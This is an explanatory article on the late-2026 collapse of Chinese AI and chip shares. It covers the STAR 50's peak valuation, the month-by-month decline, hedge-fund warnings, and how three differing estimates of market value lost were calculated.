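# Losses and market upheaval in China's AI sector in late 2026

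## China's AI share boom up to June 2026

*Why China's AI bubble is bursting* (2026), by Rafi Schwartz, is a short explainer on the slump in the shares of Chinese AI companies and their suppliers, published in the US edition of the news magazine The Week on 6 November 2026. Schwartz wrote that China's bet on AI had created "billions in losses and a major market upheaval". His figures come from a Reuters analysis of 26 October, which The Straits Times carried as *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). Reuters reported that the STAR 50, an index of leading Chinese chip and AI shares, had fallen 40% in less than four months, with a loss of about US$480 billion in market value. Part of Schwartz's argument, drawn from the Financial Times, is that American AI firms charge for access to models they keep to themselves, while Chinese labs are more willing to give away open-weight models,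 which anyone can download and run, and charge for processing power. This lowers prices and makes it doubtful whether revenue can pay for the next, more powerful models.

High starting prices explain much of the fall's size. The STAR 50 peaked on 30 June 2026 after rising by about three quarters in three months, and its companies were by then trading at nearly 250 times their profits for the past year.

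### The markets and the measures

Mainland China has two main stock exchanges, in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The yuan-priced shares that trade there are called A-shares, and small private investors do most of the trading. Hong Kong has its own exchange, currency and rules. Shares of mainland companies that trade in Hong Kong are called H-shares. Foreigners can also buy many A-shares through a trading link between Hong Kong and the mainland exchanges.

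Four indexes matter for what follows:

- The STAR 50 covers 50 large companies on Shanghai's technology board, the STAR Market. Chip and AI firms dominate it.
- ChiNext is Shenzhen's board for growth companies, and also the name of the index of its largest members. The big makers of optical parts for data centres are there.
- The Hang Seng Tech Index covers 30 large technology companies in Hong Kong, such as Tencent and Alibaba.
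- The CSI 300 covers 300 of the largest companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen across all industries, so it serves as a gauge of the mainland market as a whole.

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A company with a billion shares at 50 yuan has a market value of 50 billion yuan. If the price drops to 30 yuan, its market value falls by 20 billion yuan, but the company loses no cash. Shareholders bear the loss, but only on paper until they sell.

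The price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the yearly profit per share. A "trailing" ratio uses the past year's profit, and a "forward" ratio uses the profit that analysts forecast, usually for the next twelve months. The ratio for an index is the total market value of its members divided by their total profit. Young technology companies often make losses, and data providers treat losses differently, so two trailing ratios for the same index can differ by a fair amount without either being wrong.

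### From stimulus to AI

The rally began in the autumn of 2024, when the Chinese government promised to stimulate a weak economy and share prices soared. AI was then one theme among several. Companies with some connection to it made up about 20% of the value of mainland and Hong Kong shares in 2024, according to a Goldman Sachs report that 赵 (2026) summarised in *AI重塑中国股市格局！高盛详解中国AI投资双主线* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

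In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese lab, released an open-weight reasoning model that competed with the best American ones at what looked like a fraction of the cost. The American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day, as D'Silva (2026) recounts in *Has China's AI bubble already burst?*, because investors wondered whether AI needed so many expensive chips. In China, however, the release suggested that domestic companies could compete in AI, and investors looked for others that could. Foreigners were also investing by the end of that year. Reuters' *Chinese AI Attracts Investors Fearing Wall Street Bubble* (2025) described global investors who worried about an American AI bubble and moved money into Chinese AI, partly to spread their risk and partly in the hope of finding the next DeepSeek.

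According to Goldman strategists led by Kinger Lau, Chinese AI companies have added nearly $5 trillion in market value since the DeepSeek release. 赵 attributes about $2.8 trillion of this to rising share prices and about $2 trillion to companies joining the stock market. Most of the newly listed companies already had value before they listed, so the total is not all profit for shareholders.

The biggest winners were also exporters, rather than the companies that DeepSeek's success would have pointed to. *高盛：AI已改写中国股市格局* (冯, 2026), an account of the same Goldman report in the business outlet Yicai, describes a group of more than 360 companies that earn over 40% of their revenue abroad. Most of them make equipment for data centres and power supply, and investors treat them as a way to bet on AI spending in the West. They returned 126% from the start of 2025 to June 2026. AI companies that sell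 mainly inside China returned 84 percentage points less, or about 42%. DeepSeek's model, which seemed to show that AI could manage with less hardware, had set off a boom that was in good part a bet on American AI spending.

### Savers as a source of funds

The government was encouraging households to move savings into the stock market, which would help to pay for the AI build-out. It hoped for a "slow bull", the term officials and brokers use for a market that climbs steadily for years, instead of another of China's many booms and busts. Regulators therefore clamped down on high-frequency trading and on borrowing to buy shares, and state-backed investors sold shares to slow the rally.

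The state was also putting money into the industry whose shares savers were buying. The Goldman report, in 赵's summary, lists a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan and a third round of the state chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan, for advanced packaging, manufacturing equipment and AI chips. About 800 billion yuan of special long-term government bonds in 2026 went to priority projects, and the second batch explicitly included AI. Companies in favoured fields also got a fast track to the stock market. Goldman judged the support broader than in any earlier round of industry-specific aid.

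D'Silva argues that small investors read this backing as official approval, and that it turned a gradual recovery into a frenzy. This is plausible, because a saver may reasonably think that the state will not let shares collapse in an industry it has said must succeed. There is less direct evidence, though the Reuters analysis cites one small-business owner from Hainan who bought for roughly this reason. The policy certainly sent two signals that are hard to reconcile, one about the pace of the market and one about the importance of AI, and buyers seem to have acted on the one about AI. Dong Baozhen, a fund manager in Beijing, told Reuters that the market "evolved into a speculative crazy bull".

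Chinese commentators call this kind of market "beat the drum, pass the flower". Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the phrase comes from a children's game in which whoever holds the flower when the drumming stops is out. It describes buyers who do not think a share is worth its price but expect to sell it before anyone checks whether it is. The phrase has spread from anonymous investor forums to the risk disclosures of listed companies.

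### The chip debuts of December 2025

Two Shanghai listings in December 2025 showed how strong demand for AI shares had become. Moore Threads, which the press calls "China's Nvidia", and MetaX both design the graphics processors that AI systems run on, and Beijing had fast-tracked their listings. Moore Threads shares rose about 400% on their first day of trading, and MetaX shares rose about 700%.

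A gain of 700% means that a share sold for 100 yuan in the offering traded at 800 yuan when trading began. The company receives the 100 yuan. The other 700 is profit for whoever was lucky enough to get the share in the offering, paid by the investor who buys it at the new price. Part of the jump may only mean that the company and its bankers had set the price too low a few days earlier. But an eightfold gap is very large, and it made the next AI offering look to everyone watching like a likely way to make a quick profit.

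### The spring surge

The rise was uneven. As late as 4 March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren asked in *If China AI Is So Great, Why Aren't Its Tech Stocks?* why share prices were such an embarrassment for President Xi Jinping when Chinese models were among the world's most competitive and factories were adopting AI quickly.

The STAR 50 gained about 75% between April and June, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026), an October article on ChinaTechNews.com that draws on Bloomberg data. It rose more than South Korea's Kospi index, which was also in a chip boom. Foreign money contributed to the rise. Foreign investors withdrew 90 billion yuan through the Hong Kong link in the following quarter, reversing more than half of the April-to-June inflow, so that inflow must have been between 90 and 180 billion yuan.

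Chinese fund managers had already bought heavily into AI hardware before the surge. China Securities Journal (2026) reported on 18 May that, by the broker Sinolink Securities' estimate, actively managed equity funds held 31.5% of their portfolios in the sector at the end of March, 17.7 percentage points more than its weight in the market. Sinolink said the funds were more concentrated in AI hardware than they had been in battery makers and similar growth shares when that boom peaked in early 2021, but less than they had been in bank and property shares around 2007.

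There was real business behind the share buying. China's exports of AI-related goods, mainly chips and servers, were 79.1% higher in April 2026 than a year before. Caixin's commentary *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (1 June 2026) attributes most of that increase to soaring world prices during a shortage, with little growth in the quantity shipped. Profit from higher prices is probably less durable than profit from selling more chips, because it can vanish as soon as competitors add capacity. Investors who value a chip company at a high multiple of this year's earnings are therefore treating profits from the shortage as if they will last.

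### What buyers were paying at the peak

At its peak on 30 June, the STAR 50 traded at more than 80 times forward earnings, according to the ChinaTechNews.com article. The Reuters analysis puts its high on trailing earnings at nearly 250 times. The index is usually compared with the Nasdaq 100, which tracks large American technology companies and stood at about 30 times trailing and 21 times forward earnings in October. At their highs, Chinese technology shares were about eight times as expensive as American ones relative to past profits and about four times relative to forecast profits.

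For the same share price to be 250 times last year's profit and 80 times next year's, profit has to roughly triple within a year. The lower ratio of 80 therefore already assumed very rapid profit growth. The tripling is only approximate, because the two ratios come from different news agencies and may rest on different data.

At a price-to-earnings ratio of 250, a share in a company that earns 1 yuan per share each year costs 250 yuan. If profit never grew, the company would need 250 years to earn back that price, so buyers expect growth. If the company eventually matures and trades at 30 times earnings, like the Nasdaq 100, its annual profit must reach 8.33 yuan per share for the share still to be worth 250 yuan. This would take about six years at 42% growth a year, the rate that analysts expected of Goldman's AI exporters over the next two years. It would take about fourteen years at 16%,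 the annual rate expected for Chinese AI companies in general from 2023 to 2028.

Even then, the investor has only broken even, excluding dividends. An investor who wants 10% a year for ten years needs the share price to reach about 648 yuan. At 30 times earnings, that requires a profit of 21.6 yuan per share, or profit growth of 36% a year for a decade. Some companies have grown that fast, but an index of 50 companies competing for the same customers is very unlikely to.

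According to Goldman figures that 赵 reports, Chinese AI companies were expected to be less profitable than AI companies elsewhere, so profitability does not justify their high ratio. They were forecast to keep 12% of their 2026 revenue as net profit, against 24% for AI companies elsewhere. Their expected return on shareholders' equity was 16%, against 29%. The low margins may belong to an early stage and leave room to improve, but the high ratio would then depend on a second assumption, that margins will improve.

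The spring surge could reflect higher profit forecasts, investors paying more for the same expected profits, or both. If forecasts did not change from April to June, the 75% rise in prices lifted the index's forward price-to-earnings ratio from about 46 to 80. If forecasts rose, the ratio in March was higher than 46. In both cases, the index was already expensive by American standards before the surge began.

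### How much of the market was AI

Goldman's estimate of AI's weight in the market has become the most repeated figure about the boom. According to 冯, it put AI stocks at 42% of the total value of A-shares and Hong Kong-listed Chinese shares, and 57% of turnover, the value of shares traded. Each yuan of AI stock must therefore have traded about 1.8 times as often as a yuan of other stock.

Goldman published the estimate in October, and it describes the market at that time. D'Silva includes it in the run-up to the peak, but the share on 30 June may have been higher, because AI shares led the later fall, or lower, because new AI companies kept listing over the summer. Goldman also defines AI stocks broadly. Its full list has more than 3,000 stocks in five layers, from electricity supply to applications, and a maker of power equipment can count as an AI stock. Counting only chip and model companies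 would give a smaller figure.

Even so, the doubling from about 20% in 2024 greatly changed what Chinese savers owned when they owned "the market". Leo Wang, a partner at Qianchuang Capital in Beijing, blamed some of the trouble on the emphasis authorities and investors had placed on technology companies' weight in the major indexes. He told Reuters that this distorted where capital went, with a severe bubble in some sectors and "a serious drain on others".

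### Warnings before the peak

There were plenty of warnings, most of them about AI shares worldwide. In early May the American investor Michael Burry compared the market with the last months of the 1999–2000 internet bubble. Prices kept rising, and on 11 May Burry invoked the boy who cried wolf but said that this time it was serious. He pointed out that the ten best shares in the Nasdaq 100 had gained 784% on average in a year, more than their counterparts at the height of the internet bubble. China Securities Journal reported his remarks alongside those of the hedge-fund manager Paul Tudor Jones, who also saw a resemblance to 1999 but thought the rise might last another year or two. On 3 June Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, said in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026) that the AI market showed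 signs of a bubble that would eventually burst, but without a date the forecast was of little use to investors deciding whether to sell that month.

Chinese hedge funds gave more specific warnings. Most English-language readers learned of them at the end of June from second-hand accounts such as TechCentral.ie's *Chinese hedge funds warn of ‘super bubble’ in the AI sector* (2026), dated 29 June, one day before the peak, and Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge funds warn AI rally has entered super bubble territory*. Both relied on one report by Bloomberg, which had obtained the funds' notes to their investors. The funds had issued the warnings before these headlines appeared, and a Bloomberg article of 15 July, republished by The Edge Singapore, traces one of them to an investor letter for May.

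That letter came from Shanghai Banxia Investment Management, a fund founded by Li Bei. Banxia held that the trigger for the bubble to burst "has already appeared" in the United States. It predicted that revenue at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, would grow more slowly than the market expected, because large technology companies would balk at the rising cost of tokens (the units of text by which model providers bill) and because rivals would win over programmers. Spending on data centres would then fall short of expectations, which would hurt Chinese suppliers.

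Wealspring Asset Management, whose head, Yang Dong, has a reputation for calling the top of the Chinese market in 2007, described AI shares as a "super bubble" in a note. It considered many AI infrastructure suppliers mediocre, with no lasting advantage over competitors and a constant need for new capital to keep growing. It said some well-known Chinese AI shares could fall by more than 80%. Wealspring's argument does not depend on Anthropic or on a drop in demand. Even if customers kept buying as much as ever, profits would disappear once enough competitors entered the market.

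These two funds were right about the direction and close on the timing, but they were in the minority. TechCentral.ie cites a May survey by the broker CSC Financial in which four other Chinese hedge funds had doubts about AI, four were optimistic and seven were neutral. Banxia had also been losing money elsewhere. One of its funds fell more than 15% in a single week in June, which Li blamed on energy, property, consumer and building-materials shares, according to GMT8 Press' *Subsidiary product's weekly net asset value drops more than 15%* (2026). A manager who holds those shares while AI soars has a motive to call AI a bubble. That does not make the argument wrong, but it may explain why investors found it easy to ignore. By late June an index of Chinese AI shares had gained more than 35% since January, against 5% for the main benchmark, and cautious investors had missed large gains.

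There was a warning sign in the market on 23 June, when South Korea's Kospi fell 10% and the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix fell 12%. Caixin's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble Amid South Korea AI Rout* (2026) attributed the fall to a retreat from AI bets and to regulators' warnings about funds that invest with borrowed money. The STAR 50 still reached its high a week later.

On the day of that high, the Shanghai exchange's website carried China Daily's *A shares stay resilient amid global jitters* (2026). Xia Fanjie, a strategist at the broker China Securities, expected AI and computing, along with policies announced in Shanghai in mid-June, to keep the slow bull market going. The economist Yang Weiyong rejected the comparison with 2000 because most internet companies then had lacked a workable way to make a profit, whereas AI was already used in many industries. This was a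 fair description of the technology, but it did not address whether the companies in the STAR 50 could earn eight times as much as they did, or how long their shareholders would wait.

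## When the fall began and how it proceeded

Chinese AI shares began to fall on 1 July 2026, the day after the STAR 50 peaked, but other parts of the market had started falling earlier. Hong Kong's technology shares lost 19% in the first half of the year, while mainland AI shares were still booming. The combined value of all mainland shares peaked in May, and Bloomberg measures its estimated $2.4 trillion loss from that peak, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China’s Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026). The CSI 300 peaked on 22 June and entered a bear market on 22 October, which by convention means it had fallen at least 20% from a recent high. By then the STAR 50 had lost about 40%.

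On the mainland, the broader market began to fall first, and chip and AI shares were the last to follow. Losses measured from May therefore include much more than the fall in AI shares.

### Highs and losses by index

The table compares each index's June high with its levels in late November, when most were near their lowest, and in early December. It includes the Shenzhen Component, a broad index of Shenzhen shares.

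| Index | Highest close | Late November | Fall from high | Early December | Fall from high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 50 | 2,208 (30 June) | 1,170 (26 Nov) | 47.0% | 1,361 (4 Dec) | 38.4% |
| ChiNext | 4,360 (22 June) | 2,190 (26 Nov) | 49.8% | 2,354 (4 Dec) | 46.0% |
| Shenzhen Component | 16,373 (22 June) | 10,084 (26 Nov) | 38.4% | 10,701 (4 Dec) | 34.6% |
| CSI 300 | 5,060 (22 June) | 3,898 (25 Nov) | 23.0% | 4,060 (3 Dec) | 19.8% |
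| Hang Seng Tech | Before June; down 19% in January–June | Two-year low | – | 3,469 (4 Dec) | – |

Several of these closes are calculated from later figures. For example, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) put the STAR 50 at 1,635.96 on 31 July after falling 25.90% that month, so the index must have closed June at about 2,208. The December levels come from the daily closing reports of Chinese financial news sites: 金融界's *A股收评* (2026) for 3 December, and 证券时报's *A股收报*, 东方财富网's *A股收评* (2026) and 中金在线's *港股收评* (2026) for 4 December.

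The high for ChiNext is the least certain. The index closed at about 4,360 on 22 June, judging by the next morning's opening prices in China Daily (2026), but it may have closed a little higher in the last days of the month, which would make its fall slightly larger than the table shows. The error is probably small, because *중 기술주 지수 시총, 2300조 증발"…창업판 지수 6월 대비 49% 하락* (안, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article, reports Bloomberg's 22 November calculation of a 49% fall since June.

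On 4 December, the STAR 50 was 38% below its high. It would need to rise by 62% to recover, because the percentage gain is measured from a lower starting point.

### June: Hong Kong falls while Shanghai climbs

Asian shares fell in two waves of selling in June. The first came on 8 June, after unusually strong US employment figures convinced investors that the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates. Higher rates hurt the shares of companies whose profits are expected far in the future, because investors can earn more from bonds in the meantime. Hong Kong is especially exposed because it pegs its currency to the US dollar and its rates tend to follow American ones. In early trading, the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 3.1% and the STAR 50 fell 4.2%, according to *Hong Kong stocks slump as AI rallies in Asia unwind* (Zhang, 2026).

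The second wave lasted most of the week of 22 June. By midday on Friday 26 June, the Hang Seng Index, Hong Kong's main share index, was heading for a weekly loss of 5.8%, which would have been its worst since April 2025. The Hang Seng Tech Index had dropped almost 4% that morning. Zhang (2026), in *Hang Seng Index heads for worst week in over a year*, attributed the selling to the Federal Reserve's tougher stance and to investors wanting more evidence that AI could earn enough to justify the spending on it. Weak consumer spending in China was another worry for the big internet companies.

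By the end of these weeks, Hong Kong's Hang Seng Index had fallen 11% for the half-year and its technology index 19%, while mainland China's CSI 300 had risen 7.6%. Zhang (2026), in *Hong Kong shares drop 11% in first half on Fed pivot*, attributes this partly to Hong Kong's lack of AI hardware companies. Alibaba and Tencent, which weigh heavily in the city's indexes, had yet to convince investors that they could make money from AI. New listings also drew money away from existing shares, as companies raised $26.4 billion in Hong Kong offerings in those six months, 84% more than a year before.

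Hong Kong's early losses therefore had little to do with the end of an AI boom, because its main companies had never fully joined the boom. The timing also differed, with the broad Hong Kong market falling mostly before July. On 4 December the Hang Seng Index stood at 22,272, only about 1% below its level at midday on 26 June, although Hong Kong technology shares had fallen to a two-year low in November.

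On the mainland, AI shares recovered from each of the June sell-offs. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, rose 14.2% on 18 June to a record 1,507 yuan, City News Service reported. The Shenzhen Component reached its highest level in more than eleven years on 22 June, then fell 3.17% the next day, according to Trading Economics' *The Shangai Composite Index Closes 1.37% Lower* (2026). The CSI 300 also peaked on 22 June and did not regain that level.

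The STAR 50 kept rising for six more trading days, gaining about 13% between 22 and 30 June while the CSI 300 fell 1.6%. On 30 June investors again bought AI shares, as Trading Economics' *The Shangai Composite Index Closes 0.56% Higher* (2026) records, and Cambricon gained another 7.7%. In the final part of the rally, chip and AI shares thus rose sharply while the rest of the market had stalled. Such a narrow rally is often a bad sign, though that is much easier to see afterwards.

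### July: the "blip"

By the middle of July the STAR 50 had fallen by more than 10%. Fund managers and analysts mostly expected the drop to be temporary. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese AI stock trade remains intact despite 10% correction, Fed jitters*, reported on 15 July that the fund company HSBC Jintrust and the Swiss bank UBS both held this view. They blamed short-term causes: investors taking profits, a huge share offering by the memory-chip maker CXMT, and the possibility of higher American interest rates. But they also pointed to strong earnings at AI companies and global investors' wish to hold more Chinese assets. Chen Ping, a fund manager at HSBC Jintrust, thought capital spending on AI might grow by about 50% a year until 2030.

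The forecast proved wrong within two weeks. The STAR 50, already 10% below its high, had fallen a further 18% by 31 July. It lost 25.9% over the month, which more than erased June's 26% gain and left the index below its end-of-May level of 1,751.32 (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). It was still about 4% higher than at the end of April.

Chen's argument about earnings may well have been right. The Reuters analysis in The Straits Times put the STAR 50 at about 100 times trailing earnings in late October, down from nearly 250 at its high. With unchanged profits, a 40% fall in prices would have lowered that ratio only to about 150. To bring it to 100, the past year's profits must have risen by roughly half, unless changes in the index's membership account for part of the difference. Shares fell while companies were earning more because investors were paying much less for each yuan of profit. With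 shares so expensive to begin with, a forecast of strong earnings could not rule out such a fall.

The STAR 50 was still expensive after the July fall, though it was a quarter cheaper than a month before. By the Shanghai Stock Exchange's measure, which leaves out loss-making companies, the index traded at 102 times earnings on 31 July, up from 64 at the end of 2025.

The July decline was narrower than the later one. The CSI 500, an index of medium-sized companies, lost 17%, and the CSI 300 lost 7.9%. The SSE 50, which holds 50 of the largest companies in Shanghai, many of them banks and insurers, lost only 2.2%.

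### August to October: from a correction to a bear market

Share prices in August partly supported the optimists' view. The STAR 50 closed at 1,632.02 on 26 August, almost unchanged from the end of July, while the Shanghai Composite, which covers all shares on the Shanghai exchange, rose about 2% over the same period. China Daily's *Chinese shares close higher as sentiment improves* (2026) described better sentiment in technology and AI supply-chain shares that day.

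The CSI 300 was meanwhile declining slowly, with few dramatic days. By mid-October it had fallen for ten weeks in a row, so the run must have begun around the second week of August. The index fell from 4,588 at the end of July to 4,276 on 13 October, a loss of about 7%, which was less than it had lost in July alone.

The STAR 50 fell sharply for a second time between late August and mid-October. On 20 October, it was nearly 40% below its June level and had lost its gains for the year, according to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026). It was then almost a fifth below its late-August level. The same review described a worldwide retreat from AI investments, as investors questioned whether spending on computing would bring sufficient returns.

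Two days later, the broader CSI 300 index entered a bear market. It fell 1.84% on 22 October to close at 4,036.30, 20.2% below its 22 June high, according to EconoTimes' *China’s CSI 300 Enters Bear Market After 20.2% Drop From June Peak* (2026). The STAR 50 had entered a bear market in July. AI may not be the only reason so broad an index fell. The analysts cited by EconoTimes also mentioned excess capacity, competition and consumer confidence, and official figures showed September retail sales only 1.1% higher than a year before. Economic growth had picked up, however, from 4.3% in the second quarter to 4.5% in the third. Shaun Rein of the China Market Research Group called the situation a "crisis of confidence" rather than an economic crisis.

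The CSI 300's first bear market, strictly defined as a fall of at least 20% from its high, lasted one day. The index rose 1.7% on 23 October, which left it about 19% below its high, according to EconoTimes' *China’s Stock Slide Puts Earnings Forecasts Under Pressure* (2026). It still lost 1.6% over the week, its eleventh weekly loss in a row. Crossing the 20% threshold has no direct effect on companies or their shareholders, but the "bear market" label made headlines, and by then the most exposed shares had lost twice as much.

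### November and December: new lows and a violent rebound

The 40% figure in most English-language accounts dates from October, before the worst of the fall. The CSI 300 closed at 3,898 on 25 November, 23% below its high. The STAR 50 stood at about 1,170 the next day, down 28% since late August. Its fall came in two stages of similar size, in July and from September to November, with a calm August between them. By late November, ChiNext had lost half its value.

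The market rebounded on Friday 27 November, around the time China's premier called for support for it. By the midday break the STAR 50 was up 4.43% and ChiNext 3.79%, led by chipmakers, and more than 4,600 shares had risen, according to EconoTimes' *China Growth Shares Advance as Shanghai Composite Moves Above 3,600* (2026). Banks and coal companies fell, which suggests that investors were moving money out of safe shares and back into technology. A larger jump after lunch took the STAR 50's gain above 11% soon after half past one, according to a headline listed with 第一财经's *科创50指数跌超3%* (2026).

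Buying continued on Monday, and the STAR 50 closed at about 1,422, up more than 21% in two trading days. Many investors call a 20% rise from a low a bull market, and by that convention the index had left its bear market. Market professionals quoted by 第一财经 that evening thought the heavy trading and large gains confirmed a bottom, at least for now.

The STAR 50 fell 3.54% on Tuesday 1 December, according to 金融界's *A股收评* (2026). Turnover in Shanghai and Shenzhen fell by 424 billion yuan to 1.9 trillion. One day's loss does not rule out that the market had already bottomed. But the size of the rebound was weak evidence that the decline had ended, because very large daily gains are common in falling markets when prices are low and many traders are betting on a further drop.

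The next heavy fall came on 4 December. ChiNext lost 4.48%, the Shenzhen Component 3.03% and the STAR 50 1.6%, and more than 5,000 stocks fell. Turnover rose by almost 400 billion yuan, so thin trading does not explain the fall. Makers of optical parts and communications equipment, which have more weight in ChiNext than in the STAR 50, were among the biggest losers. Banks and liquor companies rose.

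News from the United States appears to have set off the selling. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was behind its internal revenue target for the fourth quarter. According to 中金在线, OpenAI's November revenue was about $50 billion at an annual rate, roughly the same as in September and 20% below the company's goal. The story began to circulate in China at around ten in the morning, and markets across Asia fell at about the same time. A link is likely because many Chinese companies sell to American data centres, though the analysts quoted in 证券时报 called it only a possibility.

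By that evening ChiNext had lost more than half of its gains from 27 and 30 November, and the STAR 50 had lost about a quarter. On 3 December the CSI 300 had closed 19.8% below its June high, and a further loss of 0.3% would return it to a bear market. It almost certainly re-entered one on 4 December, when the Shanghai and Shenzhen markets both fell by much more than that.

### The Nasdaq, South Korea and Taiwan

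Share prices in China and abroad did not move together. In June prices fell most sharply in South Korea and Taiwan, where investors had borrowed record amounts to buy shares. Investors who borrow may have to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further. On 8 June South Korea's Kospi lost more than 7% and Taiwan's Taiex fell 4.3%. On 26 June the Kospi lost as much as 9%, the South Korean exchange halted trading for 20 minutes, and the Taiex fell 3%. At comparable points on those days the STAR 50 was down 4.2% and 2.6%, and it later reached new highs, which the CSI 300 did not.

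After June the comparison with America reversed. The Nasdaq reached a record in early October, three months into the fall of the STAR 50. In late October the Nasdaq was 6% below that record, while the STAR 50 was down 40%. A general collapse of AI shares cannot have caused the fall in Chinese AI shares in July and September, because American investors were still paying record prices. In its analysis, Reuters likewise described technology shares outside China as unsteady and those in China as having already crashed.

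American AI shares also fell heavily in November. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg figures, reported that Nvidia lost more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, a period in which its chief executive resigned. The Chinese lows of late November therefore came during a wider sell-off, unlike the July fall. The markets moved together again on 4 December, when the Kospi went from a gain of 3% to a loss of more than 2% and Nasdaq futures fell by nearly 2%.

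South Korean shares had risen far more. The Kospi more than doubled between January and early June, so it would have had to fall by more than half from that level to be below where it began the year. The June sell-offs were far smaller than that, and Reuters' description of markets outside China makes it very likely that the Kospi was still well up for the year in late October. The Nasdaq was close to its record then, so it was probably up for the year too.

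The STAR 50, the index at the centre of the bubble, was at about 1,361 on 4 December, up 1% from 1,344.20 at the end of 2025. Eight days earlier it had been down 13% for the year. Despite the recovery, it was still 38% below its level on 30 June. The Shanghai Composite was down 9% for the year, and the CSI 300 was down 12% as of 3 December. Hong Kong's technology shares, which had missed the boom, were down as well.

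## How the loss totals were counted

News reports give three very different estimates of the total market value lost. They differ because they cover different shares over different periods.

| Total | Shares covered | Period | Counted by | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $480 billion | The 50 companies in the STAR 50 | End of June to late October | Reuters | Shenzhen, Hong Kong and smaller Shanghai technology companies |
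| About $1.7 trillion | Members of three technology indexes | End of June to 20 November | Bloomberg | Companies outside the three indexes; Hong Kong's losses before July |
| About $2.4 trillion | All mainland shares | May to about 22 October | Bloomberg | Hong Kong; the new lows of November |

### About $480 billion: the STAR 50

In an analysis carried by The Straits Times, Reuters gave this total alongside the STAR 50's 40% fall but did not explain its method. The obvious method is to subtract the combined market value of the index's 50 members in late October from their combined value at the peak.

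Later articles use different starting dates. Chang (2026), in *China AI stock bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%*, counts from a peak in June, and Tiarsmith (2026), in *Investors Who Piled Into China's AI Boom Just Watched About $480 Billion*, counts from one in July. Caixin's *Global Tech Rout Erases Gains in China’s AI Stocks, Jolts Mutual Funds* (2026) gives an early-July peak of 2,255.25, which is probably the highest level the index reached during trading. That is only 2% above the highest close, on 30 June, so the choice of date hardly affects such a rough total.

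If $480 billion was 40% of the peak value, the peak was $480 billion ÷ 0.40, or about $1.2 trillion, and the 50 companies would have been worth about $720 billion in late October. To return to the peak, they would have to gain $480 billion, a rise of 67%.

The same peak value gives a rough estimate for later dates. On 26 November, with the index 47% below its high, the loss was about $560 billion. By 4 December, after the rebound, it was about $460 billion, slightly less than when Reuters counted. These estimates assume that the companies' total value fell and rose by the same percentages as the index, which is only approximately true because the index gives more weight to companies with more freely tradable shares.

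The $480 billion lost by late October was also close to the roughly $510 billion gained between April and June. The STAR 50 rose about 75% in those three months, which implies that the same companies were worth roughly $690 billion at the end of March. An investor who bought the whole index then and kept it was still slightly ahead in late October. People who bought near the top lost heavily, and some of their money had gone to the earlier owners who sold to them.

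The phrase "billions in losses" in The Week's article best fits this total, though "hundreds of billions" would have been more informative. Schwartz took his figures from the Reuters analysis, and Bloomberg published its $1.7 trillion estimate 16 days after his article appeared. The $2.4 trillion estimate already existed, but it covers many companies unrelated to AI.

### About $1.7 trillion: three technology indexes

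Bloomberg published this total on Sunday 22 November, so it can include prices only up to Friday 20 November. Al Bayan's *1.7 تريليون دولار خسائر أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي الصينية* (2026), an article in a Dubai newspaper, and 안 both describe it as the combined market value lost since the end of June by shares in three technology indexes. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Bubble Has Burst*, names the indexes as the Hang Seng Tech, ChiNext and the STAR 50. Faisal writes for a small Pakistani technology site, but the list is credible because the other two accounts of Bloomberg's report mention the same indexes or a fund that tracks one of them.

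In its headline, Al Bayan calls the total a loss on Chinese AI shares, which is too broad a description. The Hang Seng Tech Index includes the food-delivery company Meituan, and ChiNext includes the battery maker CATL. The total also omits AI companies on Shanghai's main board and those on the STAR Market that are too small or too new for the STAR 50.

The STAR 50 probably accounts for only about 30% of the total loss. According to Al Bayan, all three indexes were down for the year, so the STAR 50 was at least 39% below its high. Six days later it was 47% below. From a peak value of $1.2 trillion, those declines equal a loss of $470 billion to $560 billion. More than $1.1 trillion of the total must have come from companies in the Shenzhen and Hong Kong indexes.

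The total may count some companies twice. The chipmaker SMIC, for example, is listed in both Hong Kong and Shanghai and is large enough for both cities' technology indexes. None of the three accounts mentions correcting for this.

The end-of-June starting date fits the mainland better than Hong Kong, where technology shares had been falling since the start of the year. The Business Times' *China misses out on AI boom as stocks trail* (2026) reported on 30 June that Tencent and Alibaba had already lost $337 billion between them. A count from the end of June excludes that loss, which equals about a fifth of the $1.7 trillion.

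### About $2.4 trillion: the whole mainland market

The largest total circulated widely in the last week of October. Reed (2026) credits it to Bloomberg in *Chinese markets lose trillions as race for AI supremacy with US*, a Guardian report of 27 October. It comes from a Bloomberg report that EconoTimes summarised on 23 October. Bloomberg blamed the losses on doubts about AI, weak demand at home and the lack of a broad government spending package.

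The $2.4 trillion lost since May covers every company listed on the mainland exchanges, including banks, liquor makers and property companies. The Guardian report makes it look more like a technology loss than it is by describing the STAR 50's 40% fall since June and then attributing the $2.4 trillion to "the precipitous drop".

Counting from May also reduces how much of the $2.4 trillion loss the STAR 50 can account for, because the index was still rising in May and June. In late October it was about 24% below its level at the end of May. Based on the peak value worked out above, that is a loss of about $230 billion, or a tenth of the total. Reuters' figure of $480 billion, a fifth of the total, is larger because half of that loss only cancelled gains made in June.

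AI companies outside the STAR 50, especially in Shenzhen, account for more of the total, though it is hard to say how much. *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, cites Goldman's estimate that AI companies make up 42% of the market's value. Taking 42% of $2.4 trillion gives about $1 trillion, but this is little better than a guess, because Goldman's share includes Hong Kong and AI shares did not fall at the same rate as other shares.

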